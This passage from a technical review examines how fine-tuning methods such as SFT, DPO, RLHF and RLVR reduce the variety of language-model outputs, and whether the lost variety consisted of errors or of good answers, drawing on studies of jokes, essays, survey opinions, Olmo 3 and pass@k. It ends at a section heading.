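Repeated content is easier to count in jokes. In *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!*, Jentzsch and Kersting (2023) asked ChatGPT about a thousand times for a joke between January and March 2023, using ten different wordings and starting a new conversation each time. Of the 1,008 jokes, 348 remained after they removed exact duplicates, and 128 remained when they also ignored opening phrases and formatting. After they grouped different wordings of the same pun, 25 jokes accounted for about 90% of the 1,008.

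Four jokes made up half of the total. The most common, which appeared 140 times, was about a scarecrow who won an award for being "outstanding in his field". Based on the published counts, two jokes picked at random would be the same more than 7% of the time. This is the collision probability, the measure Skobelev and colleagues use. By that measure, ChatGPT's jokes were no more varied than if each had been picked at random from 14 equally likely jokes.

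The repetition may have kept the average quality up, because all 25 jokes already existed online and most of them work. When ChatGPT altered a joke, it sometimes lost the point. In one altered joke, originally about a watch, a man put his money in the blender because "He wanted to make time fly." Jentzsch and Kersting did not test a base model, so they can't show that fine-tuning caused the repetition. But Klypa and Cherednichenko found that Mistral-12B began repeating jokes after supervised fine-tuning, which makes that cause plausible.

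*Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (Padmakumar and He, 2023) did include a base model, davinci. In the study, 38 writers wrote 300 short argumentative essays on ten topics, such as the most important things students learn at school. They wrote a third of the essays alone, a third with davinci, and a third with text-davinci-003. When a writer pressed a key, the model suggested five ways to continue the text, which the writer could accept, edit or reject. To avoid making the suggestions artificially alike, the researchers used a temperature of 0.9 and a setting that discourages repeated words.

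| | Writing alone | With davinci | With text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of key points in essays on the same topic | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.166 |
| Share of key points that were distinct | 94.1% | 92.7% | 87.7% |
| Similarity of the five suggestions | – | 0.11 | 0.20 |

The similarity scores measure shared wording on a scale from 0 to 1. The share of distinct points depends on how alike two points must be to count as the same, but text-davinci-003 gave the lowest share at all four thresholds the researchers tried. Essays written with text-davinci-003 were significantly more alike than essays written alone, but essays written with davinci were not. The effect on whole essays was fairly small, partly because the models wrote only about a third of the text. The writers' own contributions did not become more alike.

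This experiment provides some evidence that davinci's extra variety was useful. Writers accepted suggestions about 71% of the time with davinci and 70% with text-davinci-003, so they found the base model's suggestions about as usable. Continuing an essay is the kind of task a base model learns, and a writer who sees five suggestions needs only one good one. Davinci's suggestions may therefore have been worse on average but just as good at their best, though Padmakumar and He did not measure quality separately. Text-davinci-003 was also fine-tuned from a different base model than davinci, so fine-tuning may not explain the whole difference in variety.

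Hamilton (2024), in *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration*, looked for similarities among stories written from different prompts. Each of three fine-tuned OpenAI models wrote 1,458 stories at a temperature of 1. The prompts varied the described author's education, ethnicity, gender and sexual orientation, as well as the audience and the type of story. A program grouped the stories by recurring topics.

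The newest model, gpt-3.5-turbo, which ran the free version of ChatGPT, was the most repetitive. It returned to the same subjects and to names such as Amara, Rachel and Mary, whatever author the prompt described. The program found no coherent topic for most stories from text-davinci-003 and from davinci-instruct-beta, an early model that had learned only by imitation. Hamilton suspects that too much fine-tuning caused the repetition. But text-davinci-003 had also gone through RLHF, so RLHF alone doesn't explain why gpt-3.5-turbo was more repetitive. OpenAI had also trained gpt-3.5-turbo further for conversation, and the study had no base model for comparison.

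### Opinions and confidence

People's answers to an opinion survey provide a standard for how varied a model's answers should be. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues gave nine language models 1,498 multiple-choice questions from surveys of the US public. They compared the probability each model gave to each answer with the share of people who chose it.

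Their agreement score ranges from 0 to 1. It is lower when more of the model's probability would have to move, or move farther along the scale of answers, to match the people's distribution. Suppose people divide evenly among four answers from "a great deal" to "not at all". A model that always gives one of the two extreme answers scores 0.5, one that always gives a middle answer scores 0.67, and one that divides its probability evenly scores 1.

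The table shows agreement with people who described their politics as moderate.

| Model | Training | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| ada | Much smaller base model than davinci | 0.822 |
| davinci | Base model | 0.792 |
| text-davinci-001 | Imitation, starting from davinci | 0.716 |
| text-davinci-002 | Imitation, starting from code-davinci-002 | 0.763 |
| text-davinci-003 | RLHF | 0.705 |

Fine-tuning davinci by imitation lowered its agreement with people from 0.792 to 0.716. The score reflects more than variety. Ada scored higher than the far more capable davinci, probably because a model that is uncertain of the answer spreads its probability widely, which scores well wherever people are divided. Fine-tuning also changed which opinions the models favored. Between davinci and text-davinci-003, agreement fell by 0.111 with very conservative people but by only 0.053 with liberals.

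Text-davinci-003 assigned more than 99% probability to approving of Joe Biden. This loss of variety is a serious defect for a researcher who wants to simulate a survey, because repeated sampling would produce a population with almost no disagreement. Prompting a model to answer as a member of a particular group usually improved its agreement with that group, but only modestly.

A model can also become more certain without becoming more accurate. On multiple-choice questions from a range of exams, the base version of GPT-4 averaged 73.7% and the RLHF version 74.0%. But the GPT-4 report found, as Padmakumar and He note, that the RLHF version was less well calibrated. When a well-calibrated model gives its answers a probability of 70%, about 70% of them are right.

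These results are compatible because an exam score depends only on which answer has the highest probability. Suppose a model assigns 70% probability to its top answer on each of a set of two-choice questions, and that answer is right 70% of the time. If fine-tuning raises the probability to 95% without changing any of the top answers, the exam score stays at 70%, but the model is now overconfident. Two sampled answers to the same question would agree about 90% of the time instead of 58%, so asking again would reveal fewer mistakes.

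OpenAI did not make the base version of GPT-4 generally available, so outsiders could not study this change in detail. Researchers now study such changes in open models. For example, *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) compares the calibration of Llama-3.1-8B with that of versions trained by imitation, by direct training on preference comparisons, and by reinforcement learning.

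## Where variety is lost, and how much of it was errors

Finding the training step that makes replies more alike requires giving the same prompts to the model before and after each step. Outsiders could never do this for all of OpenAI's models, but some developers of open models publish the version from every step. Measurements on these versions show which step removes most of the variety, and how much of the lost variety consisted of wrong or useless replies.

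### An early comparison of SFT, best-of-n and RLHF

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, trained their own model for each stage. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries (SFT), then trained a reward model on about 64,000 comparisons. They used the reward model both for RLHF and to pick the best of 16 summaries from the SFT model. They used GPT-4 to judge the results against reference summaries.

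Best-of-16 won most often, followed by RLHF and then SFT. The order was the same for news articles, which none of the models had trained on, and all three did worse on these by similar amounts. In a second test, on instruction following, RLHF beat best-of-16. Its advantage over SFT was largest on requests with several steps, which differed most from the training data.

To measure variety, Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts at a temperature of 1. The RLHF model's summaries of the same post were much more alike than the SFT model's, in wording and in meaning. A third measure, based on whether summaries contradict one another, showed no meaningful difference. Across summaries of different posts, the RLHF model was only slightly less varied than the SFT model, and best-of-16 was about as varied as the SFT model or more so. Using a reward model therefore doesn't by itself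 make a model write the same way about everything. The researchers did not measure how alike the best-of-16 summaries of a single post were.

In this experiment, a stronger KL penalty made summaries of the same post more alike, and also worse. This conflicts with the theory, in which a stronger penalty should keep the model closer to the SFT model, and contrasts with Mukobi and colleagues' finding that their version of the penalty preserved variety. The conflict probably arose because training ended far from the ideal distribution, though the experiment can't confirm this.

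The comparison doesn't include a base model, so it shows only what RLHF adds to the effect of SFT. It also covers only summaries. Early tests on replies to instructions found no meaningful differences in variety, perhaps because the measures suit short texts.

### Thirteen versions of Olmo 3

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) sampled replies from 13 versions of Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. All 13 had 7 billion parameters. The 15 tasks ranged from mathematics and programming to summaries, stories and questions about values. Most tasks had 500 prompts, and the researchers drew 16 replies to each prompt.

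One of the 13 versions is the base model. Six more come from two lines of training, Think and Instruct, which both go through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. DPO (direct preference optimization) trains a model on pairs of replies by making the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one, without a separate reward model. The last six, called RL-Zero, were trained by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

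The Think models reason in writing before they answer, and the researchers removed this reasoning before comparing replies. The SFT data for the Think models was about 2.3 million examples written by two other models. The Instruct models answer directly. Their SFT started from the Think SFT model, not the base model, and used about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources. In both lines, the reinforcement learning stage rewarded answers that a program could check and had no KL penalty, so it differs from the RLHF that produced InstructGPT.

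The main measure is the average distance between the embeddings of all pairs of replies to the same prompt. A distance of zero means all the replies have the same content. The table shows how much of the base model's distance remained after each stage, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 38% | 62% |
| After DPO | 34% | 39% |
| After reinforcement learning | 38% | 34% |

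In the Think line, SFT removed 62% of the base model's variety. DPO removed another 4%, and reinforcement learning restored about as much. In the Instruct line, SFT removed 38%, DPO 23% and reinforcement learning 5%. The RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's variety on average.

The Instruct line started from the Think SFT model, which had only 38% of the base model's variety left, and a second round of SFT raised that to 62%. This agrees with Skobelev and colleagues' finding that SFT can make a model more or less varied, depending on the data. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference between the two lines to the number of sources, since two teacher models write in fewer ways than many do. This is plausible, but the lines also differ in their starting point and the form of their answers, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the sources.

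DPO removed more variety in the Instruct line partly because there was more left to remove. It also removed a larger share of what was left, about 37% compared with 11% in the Think line. The researchers suggest that when a model's replies have already become less varied, the preferred and rejected replies both resemble its usual reply, which leaves DPO little to change.

The RL-Zero models kept their variety partly because they improved less. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, they got 50% to 61% right on a single attempt, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for the final Instruct model and 93% for the final Think model. They also did no better than the base model in a comparison of stories. So these results don't show that reinforcement learning could replace the other stages without a similar loss of variety.

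All the models ran at a temperature of 0.6. The recommended setting for the base model is 1.0, and lowering it to 0.6 reduced the base model's variety by about 11%. The losses in the table would have been slightly larger if the base model had run at 1.0.

Replies narrowed more in meaning than in wording. On story prompts, the average distance in meaning fell from 0.54 for the base model to 0.20 for the final Think model, while a score for variety of words and phrases rose from 0.23 to 0.80. The base model may have scored low on wording because it repeated phrases within a story, which also lowers this score. In other models, Klypa and Cherednichenko had found that variety in wording fell after SFT.

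Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether writing out the reasoning makes the Think models' answers alike. When the models skipped it, their answers stayed about as similar on most tasks, but accuracy fell by 8 to 32 percentage points on the tasks with checkable answers. The researchers conclude that the narrowing is in what the model has learned. Summaries were an exception. Without the reasoning, the average distance between summaries of the same text roughly doubled, but their quality fell sharply. On one set of news articles, the share of summaries that a judge preferred to the reference fell from 98% to 50%, so some of the regained variety probably came from bad summaries.

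### Separating removed errors from real narrowing

Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers, which users don't miss. To separate this from a loss of good answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured the distance between replies twice on six tasks with checkable answers: once for all replies and once for the correct ones only. Then

share of real narrowing = fall in distance among correct replies / fall in distance among all replies

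The rest of the drop comes from removing errors. For example, if the distance falls from 0.40 to 0.20 among all replies but from 0.30 to 0.20 among correct ones, half of the drop is real narrowing. The table gives the reported shares.

| Task | Share of real narrowing |
|---|---|
| IFEval: obeying checkable instructions, such as a required format | 83% |
| Three sets of math problems | 57–64% |
| MBPP: short Python programs | 38% |
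| HumanEval: short Python programs | Under 10% |

When a user asks for a text in a certain format, most of the alternatives lost in fine-tuning are therefore good ones. On the coding benchmark HumanEval, however, nearly all the lost variety was in programs that did not work.

The two programming figures are the least certain. On HumanEval, the base model solved only 14% of the 164 problems at least once in 16 attempts, so very few problems provide a pair of correct programs to compare. On MBPP, the distances in the researchers' own appendix imply a share of 62% to 65%, not 38%. A separate measure of differences in program structure supports the higher share. Among correct programs, this measure fell on MBPP from 0.93 for the base model to 0.59 for Think and 0.69 for Instruct, but hardly changed on HumanEval.

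All correct answers to a math problem give the same result, so the remaining variety is in how the model presents the solution. For the Think models, the measure leaves out the reasoning, where different methods would be most visible. A model that solves a problem in three ways but always writes the same short explanation would look completely uniform.

Total variety can be a poor guide to variety among correct answers, as one of the RL-Zero models shows. After longer training on programming, it solved about 66% of the HumanEval problems on a single attempt, up from 2% for the base model. Its programs as a whole were slightly more varied than the base model's (a distance of 0.44 compared with 0.41), but its correct programs were more alike (0.07 compared with 0.12).

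### What variety adds to a majority vote

On GSM8K, taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy by 24 percentage points, from 56% to 80%. The RL-Zero models gained 22 to 26 points, and the final Think model gained 0.4.

Voting could add little to the Think model's accuracy, because the model was already right 93% of the time and 16 attempts produced a correct answer to only a few more problems. Karouzos and colleagues instead attribute the small gain to the similarity of the model's answers. The Think model with one answer also did better than the base model with 16.

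Comparing models with equal accuracy gives better evidence. On a set of algebra problems, one RL-Zero model and the Think model without its reasoning were both right about 49% of the time. Voting added 15 points for the RL-Zero model and 7 for the Think model, and the RL-Zero model's correct solutions were about twice as varied. Voting changes nothing for a model that always solves the same half of the problems and always fails on the rest, but it corrects nearly all the errors of an equally accurate model that solves every problem about half the time and whose wrong answers differ from one another.

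Voting slightly lowered every model's score on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, because the most frequent answer was often the misconception. The base model's score fell too, so fine-tuning didn't cause the drop. The model with the highest pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts, can change as k grows.

### Better stories of fewer kinds

Stories have no correct answer, so the researchers couldn't split the loss of variety in the same way. Instead, they had another language model, GPT-4.1 mini, compare stories written to the same prompt. It rated the final Think and Instruct models' stories above the base model's more than 97% of the time. The Vendi Score, which measures the number of distinct kinds of story among 16, fell from 6.9 to 2.6. It is calculated from the same embeddings as the distances, and is 1 if all 16 stories have the same content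 and 16 if they have nothing in common.

The base model's stories nearly always lost, so some of the missing kinds of story were probably bad. Others may have been good ideas that the base model carried out badly. The win rate doesn't separate these cases.

Karouzos and colleagues report both the average quality of replies and the spread in quality for WildBench, a collection of requests from real users. GPT-4.1 mini scored the replies from 1 to 10.

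| | Mean | Standard deviation | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 4.0 | 2.4 | 4 |
| Instruct after SFT | 7.2 | 1.9 | 8 |
| Instruct after DPO | 7.6 | 1.7 | 8 |
| Instruct after reinforcement learning | 8.0 | 1.5 | 9 |
| Think after reinforcement learning | 7.3 | 2.0 | 8 |

In the Instruct line, the average score rose and the spread narrowed at every stage. High scores also became more common. The final Instruct model's median was 9, so at least half of its scores were 9 or 10. The base model's scores had a mean of 4.0 and a standard deviation of 2.4, so at most about 19% of them could have been that high, whatever the shape of the distribution.

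This is the pattern one would hope for, but the scale ends at 10, so a very good reply and an exceptional one can get the same score. The standard deviation also includes differences between easy and hard requests.

### Counting only distinct results that work

In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) counted how many usable alternatives a batch of replies contains, which average distance doesn't measure. They wrote 108 programming tasks that describe a program's input but leave open what it should compute. For each task, a model wrote 32 programs. A program was valid if it ran without errors and returned a result on every test input. Two programs counted as the same if they returned the same results. The score was the number of distinct valid programs divided by 32.

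The researchers tested models built on Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, including versions trained with SFT, DPO or reinforcement learning. All three methods raised the score above the base model's. Models trained with reinforcement learning also scored clearly higher than those with SFT alone, whereas DPO had no statistically significant advantage over SFT. For Llama 3.1, however, the base model scored highest on an embedding-based measure of diversity, even though very few of its programs were valid.

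Shypula and colleagues found that, among valid programs, those from models trained on preferences repeated one another more than those from SFT models. The preference-trained models therefore showed what Karouzos and colleagues call real narrowing, but they still gave users a larger number of distinct results from the same number of attempts.

An invented example shows how both can be true. A base model writes valid programs 25% of the time, and these are divided evenly among 20 kinds. A tuned model writes valid programs 90% of the time, and these are divided evenly among 10 kinds. Every invalid program differs from all the others.

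| | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that two programs differ | 99.7% | 91.9% |
| Chance that two valid programs differ | 95% | 90% |
| Distinct valid programs in 32 draws | 6.6 | 9.5 |
| Distinct valid programs in 200 draws | 18.4 | 10.0 |

After tuning, the chance that two programs differ falls by 7.8 percentage points overall and by 5 points among valid programs. By Karouzos and colleagues' method, about 64% of the lost variety is therefore real narrowing. Yet in 32 draws, the tuned model produces about three more distinct valid programs than the base model, because 24 of the base model's draws are programs that don't work.

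The tuned model's advantage disappears with more draws, because it soon runs out of new kinds while the base model keeps producing them. From about 55 draws on, the base model has produced more. Shypula and colleagues' results apply to 32 draws per task, and they say that further work should test larger numbers. They also count any program that runs as valid. A stricter standard could help either model, depending on which kinds of program it excludes.

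The study reports the same advantage for creative writing, but its scores for individual models only partly support this. The score combines the quality of the stories with how different they are, both judged by a language model. Averaged over three ways of prompting, Llama-3.1-8B scored 9.3 and a version with SFT scored 19.4. Versions then trained with DPO or with reinforcement learning (PPO) scored 19.2 and 18.8, so training on preferences added nothing to the gain from SFT. Meta's own chat versions of Llama mostly scored lower than the base models they came from.

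### Several answers in one reply

Replies can also become more alike because each one contains more. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, compared Llama 2 7B with its chat version on two sets of open-ended questions: 434 short questions on disputed topics, such as whether the gender pay gap is a myth, and 50 broader requests for information or advice. They sampled five replies to each at a temperature of 0.5.

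On the disputed questions, the chat model's replies were about 11 times as long as the base model's. GPT-4 rated their helpfulness at 4.78 out of 5, compared with 2.21 for the base model's replies. The share of words that two replies had in common rose from 0.17 to 0.36. Most of the base model's replies answered either yes or no, while most of the chat model's replies presented both sides. Someone who asked the base model the same question five times might get yes three times and no twice. The chat model would give nearly the same reply each time, with both positions in it.

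Lake and colleagues describe this as a move from "distributional" pluralism, where different replies express different views, to "Overton" pluralism, where one reply covers a range of reasonable views. To check whether useful content had disappeared, they looked for information in the base model's replies that was missing from the chat model's. Base-model replies with a lot of this information tended to be unhelpful, and the helpful ones mostly repeated what the chat model had covered. They conclude that most of the apparent loss of variety comes from removing poor content and combining good content.

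This may account for some of the narrowing in Olmo 3. On PRISM, a set of prompts that includes questions about values, the final Think and Instruct models kept only 22% of the base model's variety. If every reply lists the main positions, the replies will have similar embeddings, even though each gives the user more information than a base model's reply. Karouzos and colleagues did not test how many positions each reply contained. They count questions about values among the cases where narrowing is most likely to be harmful, because a model may come to present a single perspective.

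Combining answers in one reply works for advice and for disputed questions, where the reply can give the arguments for and against a claim. It doesn't work for requests such as stories or programs, because a story can't have five different plots and a program can't compute five different things in place of one.

Lake and colleagues' test is also unlikely to reveal the loss of rare replies, because five sampled replies per question would seldom include them. Their finding that little useful information disappeared therefore applies mainly to content that appears fairly often in the base model's replies.

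## The best of many attempts on problems with checkable answers

When a program can check answers, a user can generate many replies and keep one that passes. The correct replies then make up the upper tail, and one success in a hundred attempts is enough to solve the problem. Fine-tuned models usually do better than their base models with one attempt, but with hundreds of attempts the base models often match them and sometimes do better.

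### Success in k attempts

The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Researchers average this over all the problems in a test. Since they don't know p, they draw n attempts per problem (at least k), count the c correct ones, and calculate

estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

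where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain no correct one. Suppose a model makes ten attempts and two are correct. There are 120 ways to pick three of the ten, and 56 of them include only wrong attempts, so the estimate of pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53%. Putting the observed success rate of 20% into the first formula would give 49%. That shortcut is too low on average, while the estimator is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average.

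Pass@k equals the expected score of the best of k replies if a correct reply scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and the judge never makes a mistake. When k is large, pass@k depends mostly on rare successes. A problem that the model solves in 1% of attempts adds almost nothing to pass@1, but its pass@256 is 92%.

### GPT-3 on school mathematics

OpenAI saw one-attempt and many-attempt success rates diverge in GPT-3 itself, after training by imitation alone. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned the 6-billion-parameter version on GSM8K, their set of school math problems. It has about 7,500 training problems and 1,000 test problems, each with a human-written solution of two to eight steps. Over 100 epochs of training, the researchers measured success with one guess at a temperature of 0 and with 100 guesses at 0.7, the temperatures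 that worked best for each.

Success with one guess rose almost throughout training, even though the loss on test problems soon got worse. Success with 100 guesses peaked within the first few epochs and then fell sharply. Cobbe and colleagues explain that a model that sees the same solutions repeatedly becomes overconfident, so its guesses cover fewer of the possible solutions, which a single guess doesn't reveal.

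OpenAI's 16-epoch SFT models, whose ratings improved while their validation loss rose, belonged to the same model family and had the same kind of training, so this result makes it more likely that their replies had also become less varied.

Cobbe and colleagues needed varied guesses, so they stopped training after two epochs. They then trained another model, a verifier, to estimate whether a solution is correct, and kept the highest-rated of 100 solutions. With this method, the 6-billion-parameter model slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model that answered once. Results improved up to about 400 solutions per problem, then got worse, probably because the search turned up wrong solutions that the verifier rated highly. Pass@k assumes a perfect judge, so it can overstate what a user gains from many attempts.

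### Reinforcement learning with a checker

Most later research on pass@k concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes a solution, and a program compares the final answer with the known one or runs tests on the code. The reward is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one. The most common algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of solutions to the same problem, then makes those that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

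Unlike the RLHF that produced InstructGPT and ChatGPT, RLVR has no reward model, so an excellent solution can't get a low score for an unfamiliar style. Developers also often leave out the KL penalty, and many apply RLVR directly to a base model. But both methods train the model only on its own replies, and they change parameters used for every prompt. Results on RLVR can therefore show how reinforcement learning affects the upper tail when scores are nearly free of errors, but not whether RLHF made ChatGPT's best essays rarer.

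*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared open models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the earlier versions overtook them after tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of math problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.

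In one experiment, researchers tracked Qwen2.5-7B as it trained on 2,000 competition problems and also tested it on 821 similar problems it had not trained on.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
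| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On new problems, most of the gain in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, when pass@256 had barely changed. Most of the loss in pass@256 came later. In a comparison of six training algorithms, pass@256 on the new problems ranged from 67.0% to 69.7%, close to the base model's 69.1%. So training can greatly improve one-attempt accuracy with little loss at 256 attempts.

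Yue and colleagues also listed which problems each model solved at least once. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard problems from an American high-school competition, the base model solved 23, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of about 50 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one the starting model missed. The researchers conclude that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but doesn't give it new ones.

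### How the curves cross

The curves can cross when they are averaged over several problems, but not on a single problem, where the model with the higher p has the higher pass@k for every k. In this invented example, training raises the success rate from 30% to 90% on problem A and lowers it from 5% to 0.1% on problem B.

| Attempts | Base: A | Base: B | Base: average | Trained: A | Trained: B | Trained: average |
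|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 5% | 17.5% | 90% | 0.1% | 45% |
| 5 | 83% | 23% | 53% | 100% | 0.5% | 50% |
| 10 | 97% | 40% | 69% | 100% | 1% | 50% |
| 100 | 100% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 10% | 55% |

With one attempt, the trained model's average is more than twice the base model's. With five or more attempts, the base model is ahead because it eventually solves both problems. Yue and colleagues' accuracy figures for Minerva are consistent with this. After training, there were more problems that the model solved on nearly every attempt, but also more that it failed on every attempt.

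Ideal training would raise pass@k for every k, so the curves would not cross. With a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, the ideal distribution from the earlier section on arithmetic multiplies the odds of success on every problem by the same factor, which is greater than 1. If the curves do cross, real training has departed from the ideal, for example because a habit that helps with problem A hurts on problem B.

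Lower randomness explains only part of the loss. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its token entropy matched the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. A weak KL penalty left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower. Similarly, Kirk and colleagues found that a stronger penalty made summaries more alike.

### Solutions and lucky guesses

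In mathematics, the checker usually tests only the final answer, so a model can pass with faulty reasoning. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so someone guessing at random would have about a 23% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 256 attempts, and about a 64% chance in 1,024. These successes would be useless in practice, because a user with a new problem would have no answer key to separate the lucky guess from the wrong ones.

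Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, give an extreme case, a set of probability problems whose answers take only 30 different values. With 8,192 attempts per problem, their starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, solved every problem at least once. They propose reporting the share of problems that a model solves at or above a given success rate. On five other tests with unfamiliar kinds of problems, the starting model solved 14.9% of the problems in at least 20% of its attempts, and the model trained with GRPO solved 22.7% that often. The share solved in at least 80% of attempts rose from 1.1% before training to 12.0% after.

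They also prove that pass@k is a weighted average of these shares over all success rates. For pass@256, half the weight falls on success rates below 0.27%, where guesses are hardest to distinguish from solutions. But a low success rate isn't always a sign of guessing, and a programmer with good tests can use a model that succeeds once in 200 attempts.

Yue and colleagues had already checked for lucky guesses by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the base model gave valid reasoning at least once for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the base model did so for five of six and the trained model for four of six. These samples are small, but they suggest that guessing was not the main reason the base models caught up. Guessing also can't explain the programming results, because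 a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) automated this check in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. They counted an attempt as a success only if the answer was correct and another language model judged the reasoning correct and complete. By this standard, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with RLVR stayed ahead of its base model at every k up to 1,024.

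Wen and colleagues explain the result with a short proof. If correct reasoning leads to the right answer more often than faulty reasoning does, then rewarding right answers also makes correct reasoning more likely, on average. The proof covers the average attempt at a problem, so it doesn't rule out losses on other problems. The measurement also depends on the judge, a model with 8 billion parameters. The team checked its reliability by hand, but it may still favor solutions that spell out every step, which models trained with RLVR tend to write.

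### Whether training solves new problems

The base model could already sometimes solve many of the problems that a model appears to learn through reinforcement learning. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines 29 GSM8K problems that a small model, always picking the most likely token, got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. With random sampling, the base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts, and its average success rate on a single attempt was 23.5%. Much of the gain from short training was better formatting, and longer training also improved reasoning modestly.

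*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) explains why new solutions are hard to learn. GRPO compares each attempt's score with the average for its group. If every attempt fails, every score equals the average, and the problem has no effect on training. When a model solves a problem 1% of the time and makes eight attempts, all eight fail 92% of the time.

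Their remedy is to have a stronger model write worked solutions to 20 problems at or just beyond the limit of what the model being trained can solve in 256 attempts. That model imitates the solutions before reinforcement learning, and the cycle runs three times. Averaged over five starting models, pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. This shows that imitation and reinforcement learning together can take a model beyond its starting abilities, but the new ideas may have come from the stronger model. Yue and colleagues likewise found that imitating a stronger model raised pass@k at every k.

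A controlled experiment in *Select and Improve* (2026) supports this division of labor. The researchers fine-tuned models on artificial math problems to reason forward, backward, or in either direction, then trained them with reinforcement learning. Models with only one strategy stopped improving at about 50% to 60% accuracy on harder problems. The model with both strategies did better because it learned which one to use for each type of problem.

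Other researchers reply that most experiments stop too early. The 2025 study ProRL reported that much longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning produced new reasoning patterns and solved problems that the base model did not. According to Wen and colleagues, the ProRL team suspected that earlier work had trained for too few steps and on too narrow a range of tasks, though the team also saw pass@k fall in some cases. Training length can't be the whole explanation, because pass@256 kept falling in Yue and colleagues' longest run. The variety of the training problems may matter at least as much.

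### Overtraining

In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue that RLVR does teach models to solve new problems, but that larger losses on other problems hide the gain. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 epochs, with eight attempts at each problem per epoch. A problem with one success in eight has an estimated success rate of 12.5%, which makes its pass@256 practically 100%. Further training on that problem can't raise its pass@256, but it can still make the model's solutions more alike and reduce its success on other problems.

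This slightly overstates the case, since a single success can be luck. If a model's true success rate on a problem is 0.5%, it has about a 4% chance of solving the problem at least once in eight attempts, and its pass@256 is only 72%. But most problems solved at least once in eight attempts are much easier than that.

The measurements support the argument. Between epochs 5 and 20, average pass@1 on two sets of hard math problems rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Over the whole run, the share of training problems that the model solved in at least seven of eight attempts grew from 16% to 64%, so more and more of the training went into problems it could already solve.

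Chen and colleagues also tracked problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable early in training, but a larger number of other problems were no longer solved. Some of these changes are due to chance, because a model with a success rate of 0.2% fails 256 times in a row about 60% of the time. A second experiment is therefore more convincing. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests, while training only on easier problems tended to lower it.

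This was possible despite Cai and colleagues' argument that a group of failures should have no effect, because Chen and colleagues gave each wrong answer a reward of −1 and did not subtract the group's average. Training could then make the observed wrong answers less likely, which left more probability for other answers, including correct ones.

Their full method, Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG), gives most weight to problems with no successful attempts and none to those the model already solves fairly often.

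| | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 64.5% | 96.2% | 7.4% | 53.3% |
| GRPO | 77.5% | 93.0% | 10.8% | 46.7% |
| BBG | 75.6% | 96.6% | 9.9% | 63.3% |

BBG kept most of the improvement in pass@1 without the loss at 256 attempts. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the rise in score from 53.3% to 63.3% is three more problems solved. Stopping another training method after five epochs instead of 20 also recovered part of the loss. Cobbe and colleagues had stopped early for the same reason in 2021, although their model learned by imitation.

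### Better sampling from the base model

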